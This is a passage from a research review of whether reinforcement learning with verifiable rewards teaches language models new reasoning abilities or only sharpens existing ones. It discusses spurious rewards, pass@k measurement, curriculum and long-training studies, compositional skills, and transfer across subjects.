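A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the 21-point gain must have come from something already in the model. Shao and colleagues identified one likely source, the model's tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, even though it couldn't run the code. The model was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with any of the spurious rewards raised the share of responses containing code from 65% to about 90% or more.

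Random rewards should push the model in no particular direction on average. In a later version of the work, Shao and colleagues trace the effect to GRPO's clipping rule, which limits how much one batch can change a token's probability. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token at 1% reaches it at 1.2%, but a token at 90% can never reach it, because that would require a probability of 108%. The rule therefore favors whatever the model already tends to do. That helps when the habit is good, as writing code was for this model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise describes clipped training on random rewards as mainly changing how varied the model's choices are.

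Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable reinforcement learning results to this contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious rewards activate shortcuts to memorized answers. Results on the 2025 AIME, whose questions appeared after the models' training data ended, offer some support. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on that test, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

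The results also depend heavily on the model. Spurious rewards usually had no effect on Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo models, or made them worse, while correct rewards still helped. Model family doesn't fully explain the difference, since *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports gains from spurious rewards in a Llama model on two kinds of task. Where only correct rewards help, training must be using the information in them, so the experiment can't show that RLVR in general teaches nothing. That information might still only determine which existing habits training strengthens.

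Some of the apparent gains may come from underestimating what the base model could already do. According to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat its base model when the base model is given a standard prompt and a few worked examples. Much published work on RLVR used Qwen models, so these problems affect more than one study.

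### Small changes with large effects

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a model has to change for its reasoning to improve in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They froze the 7.6 billion parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added adjustments built from fixed patterns. GRPO could set only the strength of each pattern, using as few as 13 numbers shared across the whole model. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76% to 91% with 13 numbers and to 95% with 120. Training the model to imitate solutions reached only 83% with 13 and 84% with 120.

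Thirteen numbers take up 26 bytes, about as much as a phrase of 26 letters. That is too little space to store a course in arithmetic, so Morris and colleagues theorize that the necessary knowledge was already in the model. They add that the training may change the model's style, for example by leading it to write longer solutions.

Morris and colleagues didn't measure pass@k, so their experiment doesn't settle whether the model could solve new problems. A tiny change, such as "check each result before using it", might let the model solve problems it had always failed. The GSM8K baseline is also uncertain, because they list the same untrained model at 88.2% in a separate comparison. By that baseline, the 13-parameter version gained less than 4 points. Gains on harder tests were larger; on the 2024 AIME, for example, the score rose from 3.3% to 16.0%, compared with 20.0% after training every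 parameter. All the tests were in mathematics, and Llama models needed about ten times as many trainable parameters as Qwen models for the same performance.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the effect of RL in the text that models write. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, raising its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then tried to reproduce this gain in the base model without training it.

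Zhang and colleagues tried to sharpen the model's probabilities directly with power sampling, which aims to draw each response in proportion to the fourth power of its original probability. A response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. On MATH-500, this added two or three points, while reinforcement learning added 13. On the AIME, it did no better than always choosing the most likely next token. The test was imperfect because the method had trouble with long responses. But the result makes sense, because the most likely answer to a hard problem is usually wrong. RLVR makes correct answers more likely, including initially rare ones, and it needs a verifier to identify them.

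In another experiment, the base model wrote the text, but the trained model chose the next token wherever their preferences differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% alone. The combination of the two models also kept more of the base model's variety, solving 67.5% of the problems with 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model.

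These results fit the idea that the base model already has most of the skill, since it generated 96% of the tokens. But the remaining 4% included tokens it would rarely have generated on its own, and one such token can change the rest of the output. The low perplexity that Yue and colleagues found is compatible with this, because a few unusual tokens hardly affect the average.

### Lucky answers

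Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k counts correct answers even when the reasoning behind them is bad. Such answers are more likely to affect the score as k grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve about 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts.

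They proposed CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", the model's written reasoning. An attempt succeeds only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. If d of n samples meet both conditions, the estimate is

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(n − d, K) / C(n, K)

In the earlier example, two of eight answers were correct and pass@4 was 0.79. If only one of the two had sound reasoning, CoT-Pass@4 would be 0.50.

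There were too many solutions to grade by hand, so Wen and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek grade each one several times. They reported results under three rules, which required at least one, a majority, or all of the grades to be favorable. They also checked some of the model's decisions on difficult problems by hand.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with DAPO. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even with 1,024 attempts. The difference was especially large on the 2025 questions, which the base model could not have seen in training. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and another competition set, because the base model soon solved those problems properly, and the trained model showed no improvement on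 Minerva. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and only the AIME results support the objection.

The judge could also distort the comparison. If it wrongly approved 1% of faulty solutions, a model with 100 faulty solutions that happened to reach the right answer to a problem would have a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. This would help the base model at large K. The judge might also be biased toward careful, step-by-step writing like its own, which would help the trained model. Grading each solution several times reduces random errors but not a consistent bias.

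Yue and colleagues made the same measurement by hand on a small scale and found no disadvantage for the base model. But they checked only about 30 of its rare successes, most of them on easy GSM8K problems, and used a smaller model. Programming results are better evidence against Wen and colleagues' argument, because a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess, and base models overtook trained ones there too. Lucky answers therefore can't explain the whole pattern, though they may explain much of it on the AIME.

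Wen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that rewarding correct answers improves reasoning. Let p be the share of responses with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning leads to a correct answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. In a large group, the average GRPO advantages are

sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

unsound reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, these come to about +1.46 and −0.36. As long as α is greater than β, training makes sound reasoning more common on the problems it covers. But the argument doesn't show that the reasoning is new. If p is zero, the group contains no sound solution to reinforce, so the theorem describes how training sharpens good reasoning that the model already produces.

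It also assumes that the answer depends on the written reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, using 40 kinds of puzzle and mainly a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They measured causal importance by cutting the reasoning off at different points, making the model answer immediately and recording how much the probability of its original answer changed. They measured sufficiency by removing the answer from the reasoning and giving the rest to another model, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counted as sufficient if that model gave the same answer both times.

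After training, the causal importance of the reasoning fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and its sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On 18 tasks, cutting the reasoning short made almost no difference, so the answer was in effect fixed before the model wrote any reasoning. Where both measures were low, training the model to answer directly worked about as well as training it to reason first.

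In the theorem's terms, α and β are nearly equal on such tasks, so the reward can't favor good reasoning over bad. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (Alam and Rastogi, 2025) reports a related problem. After training on two puzzles that each had a single best solution, models often scored higher because they relied more on superficial rules of thumb.

Neither study directly contradicts Wen and colleagues' AIME results. Yu and colleagues measured whether the model uses its reasoning and whether another model can follow it, not whether each step is correct. Both measures rose on some mathematical tasks, such as advanced geometry. But their findings make it unsafe to assume that better answers mean better reasoning, especially on easier tasks. They also make CoT-Pass@K harder to interpret, because a model may work out an answer before writing anything and then explain it poorly, even though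 it did not guess. Developers may be able to improve the reasoning directly. When Yu and colleagues added rewards for causal importance and sufficiency, both measures improved and accuracy was as high as before.

### When nobody can pick out the right answer

Yue and colleagues use pass@k to study what a model can do, not how useful it is. A base model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts is useful only to someone who can recognize the correct solution, such as a programmer with good tests or a mathematician who asks for proofs in Lean. These users can run the model many times and keep whatever passes, so they lose out when a trained model no longer solves questions that the base model could.

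Someone who wants legal advice or a research plan has no such check. Choosing the most common answer doesn't help much when correct answers are rare. At a 2% success rate, 256 attempts yield about five correct answers, so any mistake that the model makes six times will be more common. Essays and plans rarely match closely enough to be counted this way. For these users, the first answer matters most, and a rise in its success rate from 30% to 90% is a large improvement even if the model learned nothing new. RLVR uses the verifier during training so that users don't need one. Pass@k on mathematics problems can't show whether the extra reliability extends to tasks that had no verifier in training.

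The distinction between sharpening and new ability also becomes less useful as tasks get longer, because gains in reliability compound over many steps. If training raises the chance of getting each step right from 90% to 99%, which is plainly sharpening, the chance of completing a 100-step project without a mistake rises from about 1 in 38,000 to more than 1 in 3. The base model could in principle finish the project too, but it would typically need tens of thousands of attempts, which few people would pay for.

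## Evidence that training can add new abilities

Several groups have reported that models trained with RLVR sometimes solve problems that their base models fail after hundreds or thousands of attempts. This would rarely happen if RLVR only sharpened what a model could already do. NVIDIA trained a model for longer and on more kinds of task than usual. Other researchers moved a model gradually towards harder problems, or built artificial tasks in which they knew what the model had already learned. These controlled experiments use open models with at most about 30 billion parameters. What they prove depends on what counts as a base model being unable to solve a problem.

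### Success rates too small to observe

Suppose a base model solves a problem once in a million attempts on average. Its chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1024, or about 0.1%, so an experimenter would almost certainly record the problem as unsolved. With 16,384 attempts, the largest number Wu and colleagues used, the chance rises to 1.6%. The model would need about 693,000 attempts to have a 50% chance.

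Now suppose training raises the rate to 50%. This is only sharpening if an ability counts as new only when the chance of success before training was exactly zero. But no training adds abilities by that standard, because even an untrained network with random parameters gives every possible proof a tiny probability.

The distinction is more useful with a threshold. Wu and colleagues call a question accessible if the model's chance of success is above a small number ε. They point out that training can raise the probability of a correct answer from negligible to observable without changing which answers are possible. In an experiment, the number of attempts roughly sets the threshold, so two researchers who allow different numbers of attempts can agree on every measurement but disagree about whether an ability is new.

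Under either label, the change matters to anyone who uses the model. At 10,000 tokens per attempt and $10 per million tokens, a correct solution costs about $100,000 on average from the base model and about 20 cents from the trained one. The base model's user must also find one correct answer among a million. A checker that wrongly accepted one in 10,000 faulty answers would let through about 100 of them for each correct one.

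Such a low rate also limits how much reinforcement learning on the problem itself can help. DeepSeek graded about five million responses when it trained R1-Zero. If it had used all of them on this one problem, it could have expected only about five correct answers. Any large improvement would have to come mainly from what the model learned on other problems.

### How easier problems supply a signal

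GRPO learns from a problem only when a group of answers contains both successes and failures. If each of G attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of such a mixed group is

q = 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show that this chance is highest when p is one half. For groups of 16:

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of a mixed group |
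|---|---|
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.0016% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 14.9% |
| 10% | 81.5% |
| 50% | 99.997% |
| 99% | 14.9% |

Easier problems can help if they share steps with the target problem. If the target takes three steps and the model gets each right 1% of the time, independently of the others, the model has a one-in-a-million chance of solving it, and training on it is almost useless. A problem that needs only one of those steps has a 1% success rate, so about one group in seven is mixed. GRPO reinforces the correct step in those groups, so the success rate rises, more groups become mixed, and learning speeds up.

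If practice on one-step problems raises the model's success rate on each step to 80%, its chance of solving the three-step target problem rises to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, even though it has never received a reward for solving that problem. Nearly every group of answers to the target then includes both correct and incorrect ones, so the model can practice on it directly.

### The curriculum study

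Cai and colleagues built a training sequence on this principle, but with help from a teacher model. They trained five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, in three rounds. Each round had three stages:

1. The model attempted each training problem up to 256 times. Cai and colleagues sorted the problems by how many attempts it took to get a correct answer, with a separate group for problems it never solved.
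2. A teacher model wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 problems near the limit of what the model could solve, including some it had never solved. The model trained to imitate these solutions.
3. The model trained with GRPO on a range of difficulty that included enough problems it sometimes solved.

The next round sorted the problems again, so a problem the model previously could not solve could become useful for training. At the start, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could not solve 113 of the 1,948 training problems. After three rounds, it could solve 77 of those within 256 attempts, but it could no longer solve nine others.

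On the 2024 and 2025 AIME and MATH-500, the curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The counts of individual test problems show many more gains than losses:

| Model | Unsolved by base model | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 15 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 86 | 53 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71 | 29 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 170 | 90 | 21 |
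| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 161 | 39 | 6 |

The row for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lists 86 unsolved problems at the start, but the model's published scores imply 53. The other models still gained 173 problems and lost 33, whereas Wu and colleagues had found more losses than gains.

The teacher makes the cause harder to identify, because imitating a stronger model's solutions can widen coverage by itself, as the earlier distillation experiments showed. Each model saw only 60 to 103 teacher solutions in total, but Cai and colleagues did not report a version trained on those solutions without reinforcement learning, or one that followed the curriculum without the teacher. So the study is good evidence that the combination works, but weaker evidence that easier problems alone are enough.

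Some of the base models' scores are also suspiciously low. The DeepSeek model in the table is a reasoning model, but its first attempt was right on only 15.2% of MATH-500, compared with 49.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The test may have cut off its long answers or rejected their format. If so, the model may already have been able to solve some of the "unsolved" problems, and training may have taught it to finish its answers in the expected form. Ordinary RLVR raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7%, above the 33.3% reached with the curriculum. That could be a real exception to the sharpening pattern or another sign that the base model was scoring below its ability.

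### Longer training on more kinds of task

NVIDIA's ProRL project tried to extend a model's abilities by prolonging reinforcement learning, without a teacher's solutions during that stage. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, describe the training of its 1.5-billion-parameter model. They started from a small Qwen model that had already learned to imitate R1's solutions, and trained it on about 136,000 problems:

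| Kind of task | Problems | Reward | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40,000 | Right or wrong | 14.7% |
| Programming | 24,000 | Share of tests passed | 13.9% |
| Science | 25,000 | Right or wrong | 25.1% |
| Logic puzzles | 37,000 | Partial credit | 54.8% |
| Following instructions | 10,000 | Partial credit | 18.1% |

With partial credit, GRPO could learn even from a group in which no program passed every test.

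The training took about 16,000 GPU hours, or roughly three weeks on the 32 processors NVIDIA used. Liu and colleagues divided it into eight successive runs. They used a small KL penalty, which grows as the model drifts from an earlier copy called the reference. The penalty helped keep the model's answers varied, but it could grow until it blocked further progress. The team therefore periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model and cleared the optimizer's record of past updates. When they extended the first run without such a reset, the model's score on programming contests dropped sharply.

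These gains come from averages over 16 answers to each problem, so they don't show whether the model can solve anything its base model could not. Part of the puzzle gain also came from better formatting. The base model often put its answers in a mathematical box instead of the required tags, so it lost marks even on simple arithmetic. On harder puzzles, the trained model often made little progress, which Liu and colleagues attribute to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge.

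Wu and colleagues did test this by comparing results question by question. The first released version of ProRL solved 36 questions that the base model did not, but failed 163 that the base model solved, a slightly worse balance than the later version's. The three puzzles on which it kept its lead over the base model were coloring a graph with 20 points, planning how to move boxes, and finding the rule that transforms a row of colored cells. Answer format probably isn't the whole explanation, because the base model eventually solved every question on nine other kinds of puzzle from the same collection.

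Some evidence also suggests that the new successes reflect a change in the model's reasoning. For olympiad questions that only ProRL solved, Wu and colleagues measured each model's perplexity on solutions written by other AI systems. Lower perplexity means the model assigns the text a higher probability. Perplexity on Claude Sonnet 4's solutions fell from 1.65 under the base model to 1.38 under ProRL. For questions that neither model solved, perplexity rose.

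Long training does not reliably widen coverage. Wu and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with DAPO for 300 steps, testing it during training with 256 attempts per question. On the 2025 AIME, coverage rose from 70.0% to 73.3%, then ended at 66.7%. On a set of olympiad problems, it fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. NVIDIA's ProRL recipe differed in data, rewards, resets and length, so the comparison can't show which of these produced its new successes.

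### Combining known skills

The three-step calculation assumes that a model will use the steps together once it has learned each one. Researchers have tested this assumption with artificial tasks, where they can control which skills the model learns first.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, trained a model on functions that transform strings of letters. If f doubles every letter and g reverses the string, then g(f("cat")) is "ttaacc". The model first learned the individual functions through next-token training and then practiced with reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues found that practice on single functions improved those skills but did not teach the model to combine them. After practicing on pairs, the model could combine functions in pairs it had not seen and in chains of more than two. Next-token training on the same data did not teach this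 skill. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations.

The data published with *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* include 500,000 training problems with single functions, another 500,000 with pairs, and a test set with chains of eight. According to *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which reuses the task, there are 24 basic functions. They can form 576 ordered pairs but about 110 billion chains of eight. That is too many to memorize, so a model needs a general procedure for applying one function after another to do well on long chains.

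Yuan and colleagues argue that pass@k studies found mostly sharpening because they tested tasks on which the base model already did well when given many attempts, leaving little for training to add. That would explain why trained models could solve so few new questions, but not why they could no longer solve some that the base models could.

Models trained on web text may have seen similar tasks before. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* rules this out by training a model from scratch on known data made up of chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers then enabled the model to solve new problems that it had rarely solved before, even when given far more attempts. Training the model on its own correct answers helped at first, but the gains soon stopped. The problems were not strictly impossible for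 the model before reinforcement learning, so the ability is new only in the threshold sense.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a less favorable result for chains of calculations in a finite number system. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts worked well if the model had already seen worked examples of two-part chains. Without those examples, reinforcement learning produced no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately. The paper acknowledges the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The shortage of mixed groups may explain the difference. A model that has never combined skills might occasionally succeed on the pairs Yuan and colleagues used for training, but almost never on a chain of three to five parts.

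Results on more realistic tasks are mixed as well. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills, often to an accuracy above 69%, and found that they usually failed on problems that needed two of those skills together. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports better results in programming, where a model learned new skills and combined them, though it had almost never succeeded before training. It suggests that skills are easier to combine in programming because a model can merge existing modules, whereas a mathematical problem may require a new reasoning step. Both studies found success rates near zero when a problem required a qualitatively different solution.

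The structure of a combination also affects how easily models learn it. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers and arrangements of operations they had not seen. They learned arrangements that split the work evenly earlier than they learned long, lopsided ones, and they remained unreliable on some of the lopsided ones.

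Two studies from 2026 support training directly on combined tasks. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that such training also improved the individual skills, while training on individual skills did not teach models to combine them. *Composition-RL* (2026) linked pairs of existing problems so that the answer to one supplied a number needed in the next. It then tested models on chains of three:

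| Model size (parameters) | Trained on single problems | Trained on linked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Training on linked pairs helped at all four model sizes, and helped the smallest model most. But these results are average accuracies over eight attempts, so they don't show that the models couldn't solve the chains before training. Together, the experiments suggest that the 51% in the three-step example is optimistic for a model that practices only single steps, but more plausible if training also includes some short combinations.

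### Open mathematical problems

The strongest evidence against a low ceiling on what training can add comes from open problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, had solved dozens of them, including the Riemann hypothesis, in the few months before December 2026.

OpenAI released 372 results on open problems in one day in October. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI classed 63% as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. About 42% came with a complete proof in Lean. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others by the time they wrote. One result shows that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, an important step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge's proof settled the following month. Another shows that no algorithm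 can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions.

The problems were still open, so the training data could not have contained finished solutions, and the systems must have done more than retrieve known proofs. Any limit RLVR imposes must still allow solutions to problems that human mathematicians had failed to solve. Simple guess-and-check does not fully explain the results either. Trying many candidates can sometimes produce a counterexample, but Leech and colleagues class only 78 of the 372 results as counterexamples. Most of the rest prove or disprove a general statement.

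These successes don't show that reinforcement learning created the ability. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls the research results AI had produced by July 2026 an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. Such a proof doesn't show which part of a system made those contributions possible. A larger or better base model might have solved some of the problems at a low but useful rate before reinforcement learning.

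Search is another possible cause. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, so the 372 results are a success rate of about 9%, counting partial solutions. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result used very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. That equals 100 to 2,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each. A model that tries one approach, notices that it fails and starts another is searching within a single response, and a base model given only short attempts would not have the same opportunity.

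Teams of agents explain less of the October results. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt. Leech and colleagues note that the average of about three hours of computing per result rules out the teams of 10,000 agents used earlier. In August, OpenAI said that finding solutions to ten other open problems had cost roughly $2,000 in total, in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. But the result on the zeta function did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure and may have taken far more computing. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also involved a mathematician, Alpöge, working with several internal Claude models.

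Leech and colleagues note that the zeta-function paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. If that is accurate, a major result came partly from combining known techniques in a new way, much as small models learned to do on artificial tasks through reinforcement learning. To test whether reinforcement learning also produced the ability here, OpenAI would have to give the base model, without that training, the same problems, tools and token budget. Outsiders can't run that comparison because they don't have access to either model.

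## Controlled tests of transfer to other tasks

Outsiders can't experiment on OpenAI's models, but they can run controlled tests on small open ones. The results depend on how different the training and test tasks are. Training on mathematics might improve a model's programming, which a program can also grade, or its advice, which must be judged some other way. AI companies are counting on improvement in work like advice, but most controlled studies measure only transfer between checkable tasks, because those are easy to score.

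### From one checkable task to another

A trained model can fail even on a harder version of the same task. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, along with an output, and asked for several different inputs that would produce that output. One function replaces each digit with its difference from the next digit, and the last digit with its difference from the first. With this function, the inputs 20, 31 and 42 all produce the output 22. A program checked each answer by running the function on it.

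A model can derive an input by working out what the output implies, in this case that the two digits must differ by 2. Or it can enumerate, writing out complete inputs and testing them one at a time.

Pang and Wang trained the model on 18 functions with four- to six-digit outputs, and required two answers. On six new functions of the same kind, it reached about 91% accuracy and used derivation in 85% of its responses. (Another model classified the responses and agreed with hand labels on 96 of 100.) They then made the problems harder. When they only asked for more answers, accuracy stayed above 80%. On functions whose outputs were longer or shorter than their inputs, accuracy fell to 6%, and the model used derivation less than half the time. When it failed, it usually kept trying combinations of digits until it ran out of tokens.

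The model could derive answers, since it did so on the easier problems. To encourage derivation on the harder ones, Pang and Wang added an equal number of training problems with bijective functions, in which every output comes from exactly one input. Over three runs, the share of responses using derivation on the length-changing functions rose from 48.3% to 93.3%, and accuracy rose from 5.3% to 21.7%. This was surprising because the added problems, which each required only one answer, were less like the test than the original problems and not consistently harder.

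The likely reason is that guessing rarely works on bijective problems. In the example above, 16 of the 100 possible two-digit inputs give the output 22, so about one guess in six is right. If the function were bijective, only one of the 100 inputs would be right, or one in 100,000 for a five-digit output. A model would therefore get almost no reward by guessing but could still get it every time by deriving the answer.

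It is less obvious how GRPO can favor a method of reasoning, since it gives every token in a response the same advantage. Pang and Wang prove that with large groups, and leaving out the clipping rule, the average update credits each token in proportion to

Δp = p(after the token) − p(before the token)

where p is the model's chance of eventually answering correctly. Suppose that chance is 0.2 at the start. A step that works out most of the digits might raise it to 0.6, which earns a credit of 0.4. Ruling out one guess among thousands barely changes it and earns almost nothing. Over a whole correct response, the credits add up to 1 − 0.2, or 0.8.

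The results were evidence against two other explanations, greater variety and greater difficulty. Adding more functions of the original kind gave the training as much variety but did not help, and by the end of training, rewards were no harder to earn on the bijective problems. The main result also held with a second set of functions.

The model's use of the method transferred much more than its accuracy did. After the added training, the model derived its answers 93% of the time on the length-changing functions but was still wrong on most of them. When Pang and Wang used three bijective problems for every original one, the model derived answers even more often but was less accurate than the model trained on an equal mixture. In a sample of 128 hard problems, execution errors such as faulty arithmetic affected 32.8% of its responses, compared with 24.2% for the equal-mixture model. It also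 had less practice at finding several answers to one problem. These results support the idea that some strategies don't depend on the details of a task, but the model must also be able to carry them out.

Pang and Wang also tested the models on mathematics, which neither training run had included. Averaged over six tests, the original model scored 35.1%, the one trained without bijective problems 35.9%, and the one trained with them 39.8%. This is weak evidence of transfer to mathematics, because most of the last gain came from three competitions with 100 problems in total, on which the number solved rose from 23 to 32. On the three larger tests, scores changed by between −0.2 and +2.3 points.

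The study also relies on one model, which Pang and Wang chose because it suited the question. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27.1% on the basic task after training, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 97.8% after 20 steps. So the study shows that a model can learn a good method and then abandon it on harder problems, but not how common this is.

### Why the 2025 studies disagreed

Earlier studies used standard benchmarks, which are closer to real uses but make it harder to see what a model has learned. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on six checkable subjects, with a separate model and 3,000 problems for each subject. The subjects were mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation", in which a model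 predicts what a piece of code does without running it.

Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose even when a model had trained on another subject, but scores in the other three subjects rose substantially only when the model had trained on the subject being tested. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the base models had already seen so much mathematics, code and science in earlier training that almost any reinforcement learning could bring out those skills. They did not measure that exposure, but the explanation fits the experiments in which Qwen models improved at mathematics when trained with random rewards. If this is right, part of the apparent transfer is an improvement in existing skills that training on many other subjects could also have produced.

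Transfer also depended on the difficulty of the training problems. When Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on harder mathematics problems instead of the full range, its best score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its best score on HumanEval, a set of fairly easy programming problems, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. A developer who picks problems to maximize mathematics scores may therefore get smaller gains on other tasks.

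*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It first compared 18 open models with the versions they were trained from, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming, and subjects such as law, finance and medicine. On average, the trained models gained 2.87 points in the subjects they were trained on and lost 3.19 points in the others. A few extreme cases strongly affect these averages, including a programming model that gained 30 points in its own subject and lost 23 elsewhere. The median changes are smaller but in the same directions, a gain of about 1.7 points and a loss of about 2.5. However, eight of the 18 models got worse even in their own subject, so they had no gains to transfer to other subjects.

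Hu and colleagues then ran a cleaner experiment. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with GRPO, each on 40,000 problems, in mathematics, in programming, or in subjects that rely on knowledge. The mathematics copy gained 3.13 points in mathematics and lost 1.81 points elsewhere. It did improve on several programming tests, but not in law or medicine overall:

| Test | Before training | After mathematics training |
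|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 17.5% | 20.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 65.2% | 68.9% |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 61.6% | 63.6% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 26.1% | 23.3% |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6% | 58.5% |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0% | 44.7% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that gains carry over between subjects with similar reasoning patterns, such as mathematics and programming, but not to law, finance or medicine. The experiment supports the claim about similar subjects better than the claim about law, finance and medicine. The copy that trained on knowledge problems also got worse at the knowledge tests, and its finance score fell even further, to 41.4%. Something about the training hurt finance performance whatever subject the copy trained on, so finance's lack of similarity to mathematics can't explain all of the fall.

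Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found much more transfer. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems in two ways. One version learned by GRPO, with a reward for correct answers. The other learned to imitate correct solutions by a larger Qwen model. The averages over four tests in each group were:

| Kind of test | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
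|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Tasks needing little reasoning | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The published average for reinforcement learning on other reasoning is 60.0%, but the four scores behind it average 51.0%.)

The clearest difference is in the last row, where imitation did a lot of damage. Huan and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because reinforcement learning changed the model less. In one example, they asked both models for a resignation email and counted the tokens that the base model would have ranked differently. They found 14 in the response from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 158 in the response from the imitating model, including many instances of "Wait". Training that leaves a model's other habits unchanged will preserve its other skills without necessarily improving them.

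Some of the apparent improvement also looks like learning to give answers that the test can recognize. On ACPBench, a planning test, the base model scored 10.7%. Reinforcement learning raised this to 65.4%, but imitation raised it to 68.6%. Without ACPBench, the average for other reasoning still showed a real gain, from 36.6% to 46.2%, and the programming score alone rose by 11 points. Excluding ACPBench has an even larger effect on the transferability index that Huan and colleagues propose, which divides the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics. They report an index of about 80% for other reasoning, which would fall to about 15% without ACPBench.

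The two studies disagree partly because they started with different models. Huan and colleagues used a base model, which still had to learn to answer questions directly. Hu and colleagues' main experiment used a model that had already learned from R1's solutions. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, scores outside mathematics rose by 1.41 points. The model's MedQA score rose from 20.1% to 53.5%, but it is very unlikely to have learned medicine from mathematics problems.

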